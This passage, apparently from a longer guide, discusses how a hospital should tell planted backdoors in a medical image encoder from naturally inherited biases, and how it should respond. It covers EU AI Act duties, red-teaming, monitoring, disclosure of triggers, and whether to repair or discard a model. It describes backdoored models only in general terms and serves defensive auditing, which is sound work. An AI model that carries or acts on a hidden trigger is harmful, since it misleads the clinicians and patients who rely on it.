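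An inherited natural bias doesn't fit neatly into this division. The hospital's X-rays could pass the Article 10 examination while the encoder still carried a bias from its source photographs, which no attacker had put there. Such a bias can still fall under the Act, because Article 15 also requires accuracy and resilience to errors and faults, whatever their cause. But a provider that checks only its own data for bias, and checks its supplier only for attacks, could miss it.

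Industry guidance can leave the same gap. CoSAI places bias detection and fairness outside its scope, although it notes that signed records could help auditors trace the source of a bias. If a hospital assigns attacks to its security team and demographic bias to its fairness team, both may fail to test whether the model responds to text in the corner of an image. One team should be responsible for all inherited behaviour.

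Reese and colleagues make three recommendations that would support this arrangement:

- Organisations should have a dedicated red team (people who try to make a system fail) or a certification body test models before using them in critical systems.
- They should combine several safeguards, including careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filtering of inputs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring.
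- They should invest in research on new defences, because models and attacks keep changing.

The first two would help with natural triggers as well as planted ones. For example, monitoring could reveal that errors cluster in scans from one machine, even if nobody had listed that feature before deployment. Reese and colleagues also call for research into reliable ways to tell malicious backdoors from natural vulnerabilities, which would help an auditor decide how to respond.

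### What origin changes after a finding

In every case, the hospital should stop using the affected model for decisions about patients, keep an exact copy of the weights, and save the inputs that revealed the problem. It should then tell the supplier precisely which file it tested.

#### Whom to notify

If there is evidence of tampering, the hospital should also tell its own security team and the site that distributes the weights, so that the site can warn other users. Telling only the supplier is risky, because someone who works there may be responsible. The hospital should avoid publishing the exact trigger until other users have had time to respond, because readers could use it in an attack.

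A planted trigger may have a legitimate purpose. Microsoft mentions triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model, which can help them recognise copies. If the supplier gives this explanation, it should be able to support it with records from before the hospital's enquiry. The hospital still has to decide whether the triggered response is safe in a diagnostic model.

If the behaviour seems natural, the maintainers of the source dataset and developers who have used it also need to know. Publishing the details is usually more helpful in this case because others can test their own models. But a natural trigger that an attacker could easily exploit calls for the same caution as a planted one.

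#### Which other models to distrust

Evidence of an attack casts doubt on everything the attacker could have changed. If someone altered the weights on a download site, the supplier's original files may be fine. If someone got into the supplier's training system, the hospital should distrust the other models produced there during the same period and any models derived from them. If the supplier itself planted the backdoor, the hospital should not trust any of the supplier's models without independent evidence.

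When a bias is natural, the source data are a better guide than the supplier's name to which other models may share it. Another company's encoder may have the same bias if it learned from the same photographs, and the original supplier's other models may be free of it if they were trained on different data. The hospital has little reason to suspect dishonesty, but if the supplier knew about the bias and concealed it, the hospital should also trust its other claims less.

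#### Whether to repair or discard

A planted backdoor is usually a good reason to discard the model. Repair may leave other triggers working, and the attacker may have planted a second backdoor that the audit didn't find. If the hospital has no adequate replacement, it could use a repaired model, but only in a limited role with a doctor reading every scan independently. It should also describe the remaining risk honestly.

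Repair makes more sense for a natural bias than for a planted backdoor, because a replacement trained on similar photographs might have the same bias, and there is no attacker who may have hidden other faults. The hospital can add scans that contradict the bias, fine-tune again and repeat the audit. If the bias is still large enough to affect patients, the hospital should discard the model.

Often the origin of the behaviour will remain unknown. If another encoder performs almost as well and passes the same tests, the hospital can switch with little loss and without settling the question first. If switching would make diagnosis noticeably less accurate, it is worth asking for the source data and testing encoders with a similar history. If only this supplier's encoder responds strongly to an arbitrary pattern, and nothing in its documented data resembles that pattern, that is enough reason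 in a medical system to treat the encoder as compromised until someone finds a better explanation, even though it doesn't prove an attack.
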